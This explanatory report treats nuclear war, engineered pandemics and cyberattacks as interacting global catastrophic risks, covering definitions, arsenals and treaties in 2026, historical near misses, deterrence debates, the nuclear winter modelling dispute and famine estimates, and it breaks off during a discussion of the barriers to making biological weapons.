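# Nuclear, biological and cyber threats as interacting global catastrophic risks

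## What are the three threats, and what makes a catastrophe global?

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and cyberattacks could each harm humanity on a global scale, whether people use them on purpose or cause an accident. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive power from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism or virus that people have deliberately altered or made. A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to disrupt, damage or take control of systems or data through computer networks. Mostly separate groups of specialists study the three threats. Some scientists now argue that the threats share causes and that one can trigger or worsen another, so assessing each alone misses part of the danger. Others doubt that grouping them helps. Both camps use the term "global catastrophic risk", but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

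### How large is a global catastrophe?

The term "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition, as Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledged at the start of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early collection on the subject. They used it loosely for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify, but one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would, even if it spared a whole region. They deliberately left the range in between vague. By this measure, global catastrophes have happened many times, and their list includes the Black Death, the influenza pandemic of 1918, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

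Other researchers set a much higher threshold. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament counted only events that kill a tenth of humanity, today more than 800 million people. The Second World War, which killed roughly 3 percent of the people then alive, would not count. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets the threshold at a quarter of humanity, or about two billion deaths. A 2026 horizon scan (a structured search by experts for emerging dangers) used the same fraction, but also counted events that severely disrupt vital systems.

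Some set the threshold much lower. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged whether various dangers might kill more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that in 2005, and few people would call it a global catastrophe. The highest of these death thresholds is two thousand times the lowest. A forecaster can consistently think that a nuclear war that kills a million people is fairly likely and one that kills two billion is very unlikely, so a probability means little without its threshold.

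A third group of definitions gives no number. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026) requires that the event threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) requires harm that would significantly set back human civilization at a global scale. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) lists three criteria, any one of which is enough: a sudden disaster that governments and private firms together cannot control, significant harm at the global scale such as a large and sudden fall in population, or the failure of critical global systems. The choice of definition matters most for cyberattacks, since nuclear war and pandemics can qualify either way. A long failure of electricity and communications across several continents could meet the third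 criterion well before deaths reached ten million, but a definition based only on deaths might exclude it.

Baum's 2009 review of the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume uses the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, and concludes that an unlikely global catastrophe may still be a substantial risk. For instance, a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of 800 million deaths equals an expected 800,000 deaths a year, more than malaria now causes.

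Existential risk is a narrower category that covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat it as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risk, set apart because humanity could not recover from such an event and learn from it. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe by every definition above, but it would be existential only if the survivors died out or could never rebuild. How much worse an existential catastrophe would be depends, they say, on how much weight one gives to the lives of people not yet born.

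### The three threats compared

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they hold about twelve thousand warheads, most of them Russian or American. President Kennedy thought that perhaps 25 states would have the bomb by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have ever built one, Beard and colleagues note, and South Africa has since given its weapons up. A long-range missile reaches another continent in about half an hour, which leaves a leader minutes to respond. Satellites and radar can usually show where it came from. Deterrence relies on that knowledge, because it works by threatening an attacker with a response that would outweigh anything the attack could gain. The blast and fire stay near the target, but fallout drifts with the wind, and soot from burning cities might cool the climate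 of the whole planet, an effect called nuclear winter. The damage depends on how many weapons people fire and at what, and it does not multiply by itself.

It is much harder to say who could make an engineered pathogen. States have run biological weapons programmes, including a secret Soviet one that broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. People disagree about whether a small group could do the same. The British astrophysicist Martin Rees said in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen," whereas others can detect the building of a nuclear weapon. Sceptics reply that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions.

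A contagious disease takes days to cause symptoms in the first patients and months to spread around the world. It also spreads without further action by whoever released it, because each infected person can infect others. A pathogen that does not pass between people harms only those exposed to it at the source. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different regions might withstand global catastrophes, groups natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together and puts the possible direct deaths in the tens to hundreds of millions or more, with famine and the collapse of health care to follow. The grouping makes sense for doctors, who face the same disease whatever its origin. It also shows why attribution, or establishing whether there was an attack and who carried it out, is so hard, because the first cases of a deliberate outbreak may look like any other illness. This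 difficulty weakens deterrence, although a government has one reason for restraint that a group bent on mass death lacks, because the disease may spread back to its own population.

A wider range of attackers can carry out cyberattacks than nuclear or biological attacks. States, criminal gangs and individuals all do so, mostly to spy or make money. Malicious software can cross networks in minutes, though the intruders may have spent months inside beforehand. They often work through other people's computers, so investigators may need weeks or longer to identify a culprit, and a government that names one may be unwilling to publish its proof. Threats of retaliation deter states to some extent, but do little to deter criminals sheltered by a foreign government. Some malicious programs copy themselves from machine to machine, much as a disease spreads between people. However, they harm people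 indirectly, when power, water or hospital care fails, and engineers can disconnect and restore machines in a way that doctors cannot do with patients.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use them | Nine states | States, perhaps small groups | States, criminals, individuals |
| Speed | Minutes to hours; years for climate effects | Days to first illness, months to spread worldwide | Minutes to days, often after long hidden preparation |
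| Attribution | Usually quick for a missile | Slow; an attack may look natural | Slow and open to dispute |
| Deterrence | Central to the strategy of nuclear states | Some hold on states, little on small groups | Partial for states, weak for criminals |
| How people die | Blast, fire, radiation, possibly famine | Disease, then failing services | Indirectly, when services fail |
| Does the harm spread by itself? | Fallout and soot drift but do not multiply | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Some programs copy themselves |

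The rows on speed and attribution suggest why the threats might be worse together. Investigators may need weeks to explain a failure in a military network, but a leader who fears a nuclear strike has only minutes to decide how to respond.

### Three ways in which the threats can interact

A shared driver is a condition that raises several risks at once. Rivalry between great powers, for example, gives governments reasons to enlarge their nuclear arsenals, suspect each other of secret biological work and break into each other's networks. A shared driver can increase all three threats even if none of them affects the others.

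A trigger is a link in which one catastrophe or attack starts another. For example, a government that loses part of its missile-warning system to a cyberattack during a crisis might interpret the loss as the start of a nuclear strike and launch its own weapons.

An amplifier worsens the harm from another threat. If a cyberattack shuts down hospital computers during an epidemic, patients die who would otherwise have lived, although the epidemic would have happened anyway.

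An example with invented figures shows how these differ. Suppose two threats each have an average chance of 1 percent a year. If they are independent, both will strike in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. Now suppose that one year in ten is a time of high international tension, and that each threat has a 10 percent chance in such a year and no chance in a calm one. The averages are the same, but both threats now strike in the same year once in 1,000 years, ten times as often. This happens because they share a driver, even though there is no causal link between them.

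A trigger also makes the threats coincide. If a serious cyberattack, *C*, can trigger a nuclear war, *N*, then war is more likely once the attack has occurred, so P(*N* | *C*) is greater than P(*N*). A shared driver produces the same inequality, because a year with a cyberattack is more likely to be a tense year, when war is also more likely. Observers therefore cannot tell a trigger from a shared driver by counting how often the events occur together. Preventing the cyberattack would lower the chance of war if the attack is a trigger, but would leave it unchanged if rivalry lies behind both events and nothing else connects them. An amplifier increases the harm, so that the two events together kill more people than the total each would have killed alone, but it need not change either probability.

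Threats can also have similar effects without interacting. S. M. Amadae, director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, told Physics Today that volcanic eruptions, climate change and nuclear winter can all lead to food shortages. This shared effect is a reason to store food or find new ways to produce it, but it is not evidence that an eruption makes nuclear war more likely.

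### How people came to name the three together

Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb were the first to organise. In June 1945 a group in Chicago warned of a costly arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. Four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, colleagues from the same circle published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the journal that later created the Doomsday Clock. A 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. According to Beard and colleagues, Pugwash helped prepare the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and, later, the Biological Weapons Convention. Some of the same people thus worked on both nuclear and biological arms control decades before anyone wrote of interacting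 catastrophic risks.

For most of that time the danger came from governments. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*, that this was about to change. The nuclear weapons of the twentieth century had needed large facilities and rare raw materials. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would need neither, and would put accidents and abuses on a huge scale within reach of individuals or small groups. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He did not include cyberattacks, although they fit the description rather well.

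Rees took up the theme in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the US as *Our Final Hour*, and gave present civilization no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Twenty years later, in the preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, Rees asked how to reconcile privacy, security and freedom when small groups could devastate the world with either biological or computer technology.

Research centres followed, including the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In 2012 Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Cambridge centre, and a few years later the physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago. According to Physics Today, only a handful of centres study several such risks, and most researchers in the area work on a single one.

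Cyberattack is the most recent of the three to be studied as a global catastrophic risk. The 2008 collection by Bostrom and Cirkovic has chapters on nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and biosecurity, but none on cyberattacks. None of the ten chapters of *The Era of Global Risk* takes cyberattacks as its main subject either, although the preface says they are important. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*, presents the new field as the study of a single class of problems. It lists nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence among the human-made dangers, but not cyberattack. The case for treating all three threats together therefore has less scholarship behind it than the case for pairing nuclear with biological weapons.

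### Who studies them, and on what evidence

Historians and political scientists study how nuclear wars might begin, while physicists and climate scientists model what the weapons would do. Their evidence includes the two bombings of 1945, decades of weapons tests and the records of past crises. The crisis records are incomplete. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use a nuclear weapon, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented it. Beard and colleagues note that the episode remained largely unknown until 2002. There is no record of the effects of a large nuclear war, so researchers depend on models, and they still disagree about how much the climate would cool.

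Epidemiologists and microbiologists have more evidence in one respect, because repeated natural pandemics have left data on how quickly diseases spread and how many people they kill. Laboratory studies also show how particular pathogens behave. But nobody has observed an engineered pandemic, so every estimate of one extrapolates from natural pandemics or laboratory studies. Bostrom and Cirkovic write that no rigorous method can give the probability of a serious biological attack by terrorists in the next ten years, whereas craters allow a fairly firm estimate of how often large asteroids strike. They still think it would be a mistake to study only the risks that allow rigorous methods, since some of the largest would then be ignored. This is a fair reason to do the research, but it gives no reason to trust a precise probability estimate that results from it.

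Cyberattacks pose almost the reverse difficulty, since computer scientists, security firms and insurers have records of many incidents and add more daily. But victims often don't disclose attacks, and different organisations collect different data. The World Academy of Art and Science compared how institutions describe global risks and found that insurers give most attention to new kinds of liability, and intelligence agencies to security. Above all, no recorded cyberattack has caused anywhere near ten million deaths. Thousands of small incidents can show which defences fail and how fast engineers repair the damage, but they are a poor guide to an attack many times larger.

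## How could a nuclear war start, and what would it do?

### Arsenals, treaties and wars in 2026

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and nearly all the rest were retired Russian and American weapons awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that states had deployed 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of these on high alert, ready for launch at short notice. Almost all the warheads on alert belonged to Russia and the United States. The estimates appear in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

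The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart old ones. The estimate of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in a year, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their view of Russia's forces. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and now has around 620 warheads. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States stockpiles today.

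New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which are meant for long-range use against the other's homeland. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the caps. President Putin later offered to keep to them informally for a year after the treaty ended, but Washington never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the treaty's expiry left the two countries' strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

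The main loss from the treaty's end so far is information. Russia's foreign minister said in February that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. But the treaty also required both governments to declare what they had deployed, and Kristensen and Korda now have to work without those declarations. Military planners who can't count the other side's warheads also have a reason to assume the worst.

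No negotiations on a replacement have begun. The United States wants a treaty that also includes China and covers Russia's shorter-range weapons, while China says the United States and Russia should cut first because they have by far the largest arsenals. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called this useful but woefully insufficient. The three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

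Several nuclear-armed states have recently been at war. Russia has been fighting its full-scale war in Ukraine for almost five years, and its officials have made thinly veiled nuclear threats throughout. India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May 2025, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) recounts, and a month later Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. By November 2026, the United States and Iran were in what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) called a frozen war of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. The conflict was still unresolved in early December, when Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the greater danger there is that its leaders will now decide they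 need them.

### Four routes to nuclear war

A nuclear war could start through deliberate use, escalation from a conventional war, misjudgment of a warning, or unauthorized use. Scholars commonly distinguish these four routes, though real crises tend to combine them.

Deliberate use means that a leader knowingly chooses to start a nuclear war. The classic case is a first strike meant to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can launch them. Against Russia or the United States this would be close to suicidal, because submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. A leader who is losing a conventional war might find a smaller strike more tempting, as a way to shock the enemy into stopping. That leader would be gambling that the enemy would respond to one or two explosions by negotiating rather than by using nuclear weapons too.

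A conventional war can turn nuclear even if neither state wants it to, because each step makes the next one easier to justify. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen described how ordinary military operations, such as bombing air defences or hunting submarines, can unintentionally destroy part of the enemy's nuclear force. The enemy may then feel that it must use its remaining weapons or lose them. Something like this could have happened in May 2025. SIPRI reports that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, but that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

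A nuclear war could start by mistake if a leader had only minutes to judge a warning of attack and misjudged it. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so the United States and Russia have kept the option of launching theirs before incoming warheads arrive. That protects the missiles, but it also means that a leader could order a nuclear attack in response to a false alarm. Natural events, harmless rockets and computer faults have all caused false alarms.

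In unauthorized use, an officer, a crew or an intruder acts without the leader's order. States guard against it with coded locks and with rules that forbid anyone to handle a weapon alone. But a weapon that needs a code from the capital to fire is useless if an enemy destroys the capital first, so governments have sometimes given field commanders more freedom than they admit in public. Peter Feaver, who studies civilian control of the military, called this the always/never dilemma: the weapons must always work when the leader orders it and never otherwise, and measures that serve one aim often weaken the other.

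### What do the near misses prove?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the evidence on how a nuclear war might start comes largely from close calls.

The best-known case in which a crew came close to using a nuclear weapon without authorization occurred on the submarine carrying Vasili Arkhipov during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. Its crew had lost contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun, and the Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The surviving accounts rely on the memories of a few crew members, who disagree about how close the captain came to firing it. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission.

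The Soviet false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, when relations were again very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, saw satellite reports of one American missile launch, then four more. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, noted that ground radar had detected nothing, and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

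On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It resembled a missile launched from an American submarine, and the alarm activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could have authorised a nuclear launch. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Within minutes the operators could tell it was not heading for Russia.

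The world may have been lucky in these episodes. The outcome might have been different if another officer had been on duty, or if the Norwegian rocket had gone up during a crisis. The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has argued that governments and scholars overestimate how well anyone controlled past crises, and leave luck out of their explanations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents in the American nuclear forces, Scott Sagan argues that large organisations with many closely linked parts fail in ways nobody has foreseen, and that safety devices can be among the causes. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The sabotage alarm rang there and at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong bell, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons before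 an officer stopped them on the runway.

Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, takes the opposite view in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017). He reviewed the known close calls and concluded that leaders' caution and sound procedures explain the outcomes better than luck does. On this view, a false alarm that somebody catches is evidence that the safeguards work. Senior officers above Petrov would have wanted confirmation from radar, and the political leaders above them would have had to order a launch.

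The two sides are partly talking about different cases. The danger in each depends on how many safeguards remained behind the one that held, and whether they could all have failed together. In 1983 and 1995 several remained. The submarine is the hardest case for the optimists because there may have been no safeguard after Arkhipov, since the crew could not reach Moscow and could physically fire the torpedo themselves. Even so, one torpedo at sea would not necessarily have started a general war.

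### Has deterrence kept the peace?

The case for deterrence starts from the fact that the great powers fought two world wars within thirty years and have fought none in the eighty years since. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period "the long peace" in 1986. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz gave the most confident explanation of it. In earlier wars, he argued, a government could hope to win with acceptable losses, or could misjudge the balance of forces. Nuclear weapons make such mistakes unlikely, because even a leader who expects to win can foresee losing several cities. Waltz therefore thought that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make the world safer.

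John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would probably have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons. In his view, the Second World War had already shown them how destructive a major war would be, and both the United States and the Soviet Union were broadly content with what they had gained from it. We cannot observe the same period without nuclear weapons, so we cannot tell from the long peace alone whether those weapons or the factors Mueller described prevented war.

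Nuclear-armed states have fought each other. China and the Soviet Union clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in 2025. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said that the 2025 conflict was among the events challenging the logic of deterrence. A defender of deterrence could answer that the conflict ended in four days and that both armies held back. These views may both be right. Strategists have long suspected that a nuclear stalemate makes small wars safer to start, since each side trusts the other not to let them grow. If so, deterrence usually prevents large wars but also creates more occasions on which it could fail.

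Eighty-one years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of low risk than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 1 percent a year, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99^81, or about 44 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would still be about 8 percent. The record counts against a very high annual risk, but it can't distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to start a war. It offers no protection if a leader believes a false alarm and thinks war has already begun, or if someone the threat wasn't meant to deter fires a weapon without orders.

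### From burning cities to a colder planet

Blast, fire and radiation could kill hundreds of millions of people in a large nuclear war. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia would directly kill 360 million people. That is far more than any war in history has killed, but less than half the number needed to meet some forecasters' threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of a tenth of humanity. Whether a nuclear war could reach that threshold or a higher one depends mainly on how it would affect the climate and, in turn, the food supply.

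In 1983, scientists including Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze much of the planet. Later studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme forecasts, and interest faded as the Cold War ended. Atmospheric scientists returned to the subject in 2007 with modern climate models. The predicted death toll depends on a series of steps, and a weaker effect at any step would mean fewer deaths.

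An attack on missile silos in open country would burn far less than an attack on city centres. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, offers four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The review committee thought it more plausible that each state would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest in reserve than that it would fire everything, as some older studies had assumed. The committee also thought a military strategy was more likely to favour targets outside cities.

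The flash of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows may blow out some flames, but it also starts new fires among broken buildings. With enough fuel and the right weather, the separate fires merge into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke. A firestorm formed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, which had hills and scattered buildings. Modern cities contain more concrete and plastic than Hiroshima did in 1945, and nobody knows how well collapsed buildings burn.

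The amount of soot from the fires depends on what burns and how completely. Black carbon, the dark part of smoke, matters most because it absorbs sunlight. The Academies found that estimates of how much black carbon city fires emit are highly uncertain.

The soot must then rise high enough to stay in the air. Rain and settling clear smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but particles can stay for years in the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins roughly ten to fifteen kilometres up, where there is no rain. Sunlight can lift black carbon by warming it and the air around it, which then rises. Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019) observed this in smoke from Canadian forest fires, which climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months. This shows that the mechanism is real, but the plume held only about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke and came from forests rather than cities. For city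 fires, Robock and Zambri (2018) searched temperature records for an effect of the 1945 bombing of Japanese cities but could not separate it from natural variation.

Scientists broadly agree that if several million tonnes of soot did reach the stratosphere, less sunlight would reach the ground, land would cool within weeks, and rainfall would decline. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) summarises simulations in which temperatures in both hemispheres reach their lowest point two to three years after the war. The oceans would cool more slowly and stay cool after the soot had gone. Damage to the ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light.

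### Where the Los Alamos and university scientists differ

The main dispute is over how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Both sides have modelled the same war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The university group around Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon estimated that the fires would put about 5 million tonnes of black carbon into the upper atmosphere, enough to cool the world for years. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fire itself in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They found that the fires would produce about 3.7 million tonnes but only around 0.2 million would reach the stratosphere, so significant global cooling was very unlikely. The two groups' estimates of soot produced are fairly close, but their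 estimates of how much rises high enough differ by a factor of about 25.

Robock, Toon and Bardeen (2019) replied that the Los Alamos team had based its fire model on the layout of an Atlanta suburb, which has much less to burn per hectare than the centre of a large South Asian city. They also objected that the simulated wind was too strong for a firestorm to form, and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, whereas a firestorm can burn for hours. The Los Alamos team answered that its critics' assumptions were too pessimistic.

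Measuring how much fuel cities contain could resolve part of this uncertainty. A group at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the climate effects depended heavily on how much fuel the fires had. Tarshish and Romps (2022) concluded that smoke from a firestorm also needs the heat released by condensing water to reach the stratosphere. The Academies note that most current models of rising smoke can't represent such processes properly.

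Andrew Ross, a historian of science, thinks the scientists' employers explain much of the split. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), he points out that university researchers have mostly found severe effects and weapons laboratories mostly mild ones. The laboratories have an interest in the case for a first-strike capability, which is weaker if even a successful strike would starve the country that launched it. Ross grants that the university scientists were not politically neutral either. Possible bias in both groups is a good reason to want outsiders to check their work, but it is not evidence of how high smoke rises, and the Livermore result does not fit the pattern neatly. Checking is difficult at present. The Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, Jehn writes, while many of the studies that predict severe effects share the same underlying simulations, so their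 agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### From failed harvests to famine

Xia and colleagues assumed six amounts of soot and used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would go hungry under each. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between the United States and Russia.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons exploded on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
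|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

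The last column is the source of the often-repeated claim that a nuclear war could starve five billion people. By these figures, even a regional war could pass the threshold of a tenth of humanity, and a larger one could pass the threshold of a quarter used in *Climate Endgame*. But the largest scenarios are hard to reconcile with today's arsenals. The American–Russian war requires 4,400 warheads for cities alone, more than all nine nuclear-armed states now have deployed, and the 47-million-tonne case requires more weapons than India and Pakistan own.

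The death toll also depends on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and that farmers and governments would adapt only a little. These assumptions account for much of the death toll in the smaller scenarios. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories in the world's crops fall by about 7 percent over the first five years, a loss the world could absorb if countries shared the remaining food. The 255 million go hungry because they live in countries that can't feed themselves and can no longer import food. With 150 million tonnes, calories fall by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years, and sharing would not be nearly enough.

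During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, governments restricted exports to protect their own consumers, which drove prices up further. A nuclear war would frighten them far more, but a total halt in trade lasting for years is an extreme assumption. Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled continued trade together with rapid adaptation, and found that the world could prevent many of the famine deaths, perhaps all of them. People would have to move crops to warmer regions, farm seaweed and make food in industrial plants. Jehn, who works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that promotes such foods, leans towards this view and says that the main obstacles are political.

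Xia and colleagues also left out some effects that would make matters worse. They did not count the loss of fertiliser, fuel and pesticides when factories burn. Jehn says this loss could cut harvests by up to 70 percent, partly in addition to the effect of the cold. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water and power systems and cause economic shocks far from any explosion. Disease would follow too. The table is best read as estimates of about how many people would have no food if a given amount of soot rose and trade stopped.

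### What the National Academies found, and what the UN will add

In a review published on 25 June 2025, the National Academies declined to say how likely nuclear winter is. The committee assessed each step in the causal chain and warned that the uncertainty grows from one step to the next. It did no modelling of its own and did not match any of its four scenarios to an outcome.

The committee thought that scientists understand the behaviour of the climate relatively well. It found the most uncertainty about the fires and their emissions, and about the effects on food, economies and societies. Those effects depend on how people behave, which also makes it hard to predict how states would use their weapons. The National Academies said that policymakers most need answers on the subjects where uncertainty is largest.

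This neither establishes five billion famine deaths as a forecast nor endorses the Los Alamos group's mild result, which rests on fire modelling, among the parts the committee trusted least. The committee recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for decades with global warming. Jehn reports that no such comparison exists yet for nuclear winter.

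The study's terms excluded radioactive fallout. That leaves a large gap in its account of the harm, because a weapon that explodes near the ground throws up radioactive dust that can kill people far downwind.

A United Nations panel is due to cover that gap. The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) set up a group of 21 independent scientists to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war, including radiation, over days to decades and at local to planetary scales. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study and that the United States abstained. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel's work spans seven fields, from atmospheric science to public health and economics. It can commission new studies, including modelling, and must identify where scientists agree and where they need more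 research. Its report, the first UN study of the subject since 1988, is due before the General Assembly in 2027, and Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* gives a target of autumn that year.

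## Could an engineered pathogen cause a global catastrophe?

Natural pandemics show how much harm a contagious disease can do. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, close to 3 percent of humanity. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Both pass Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of ten million deaths for a global catastrophe, though neither killed close to a tenth of humanity. The dispute is over whether people could cause a pandemic as bad or worse, and how many people could do it.

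### The argument from contagion and cheap biology

Epidemiologists measure contagion by the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each patient infects. If *R* is 2, one case leads to two more, then four, then eight. The twentieth round of infection has about a million cases and the thirtieth about a billion. Real epidemics slow down before that, as people recover with some immunity or avoid each other. But because early growth is so fast, a small group could in principle do as much harm as a large one.

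The tools of biology are also getting cheaper. An international project took 13 years and nearly $3 billion to read the first human genome, and a laboratory can now read one within days for a few hundred dollars. Students routinely do work that only leading laboratories could do a generation ago. Most of this is very good for medicine, but people who worry about engineered pathogens think it also means more people could make one.

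Some invented figures show why the number of people with the skill to make a dangerous pathogen matters. If 1,000 people have that skill, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, the world should expect one attempt every thousand years. If the number rises to 100,000 and each person's chance of trying stays the same, it should expect one every ten years. Martin Rees, who has long warned about what a lone person in a laboratory could do, was confident enough in this kind of argument to bet on it against the psychologist Steven Pinker.

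Sceptics can accept this arithmetic but reject the conclusion, because they think that far fewer people can make such a weapon than can afford the equipment, and that very few of those capable would want to.

### Why sceptics think biological weapons are hard to make

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, has made the most detailed case that expertise is the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she drew on past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that collecting the right information and experts did not guarantee a working weapon. Her book of the same name (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) describes the work as difficult, slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations however much a government spent.

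Much of her explanation rests on tacit knowledge, which scientists acquire by working with people who already have it and which a team can lose when members leave. A programme's organisation also matters, because staff learn and notice mistakes by talking to each other, which the head of a secret programme wants to prevent. Nobody can know that a weapon works without testing it, and tests take time and risk discovery.

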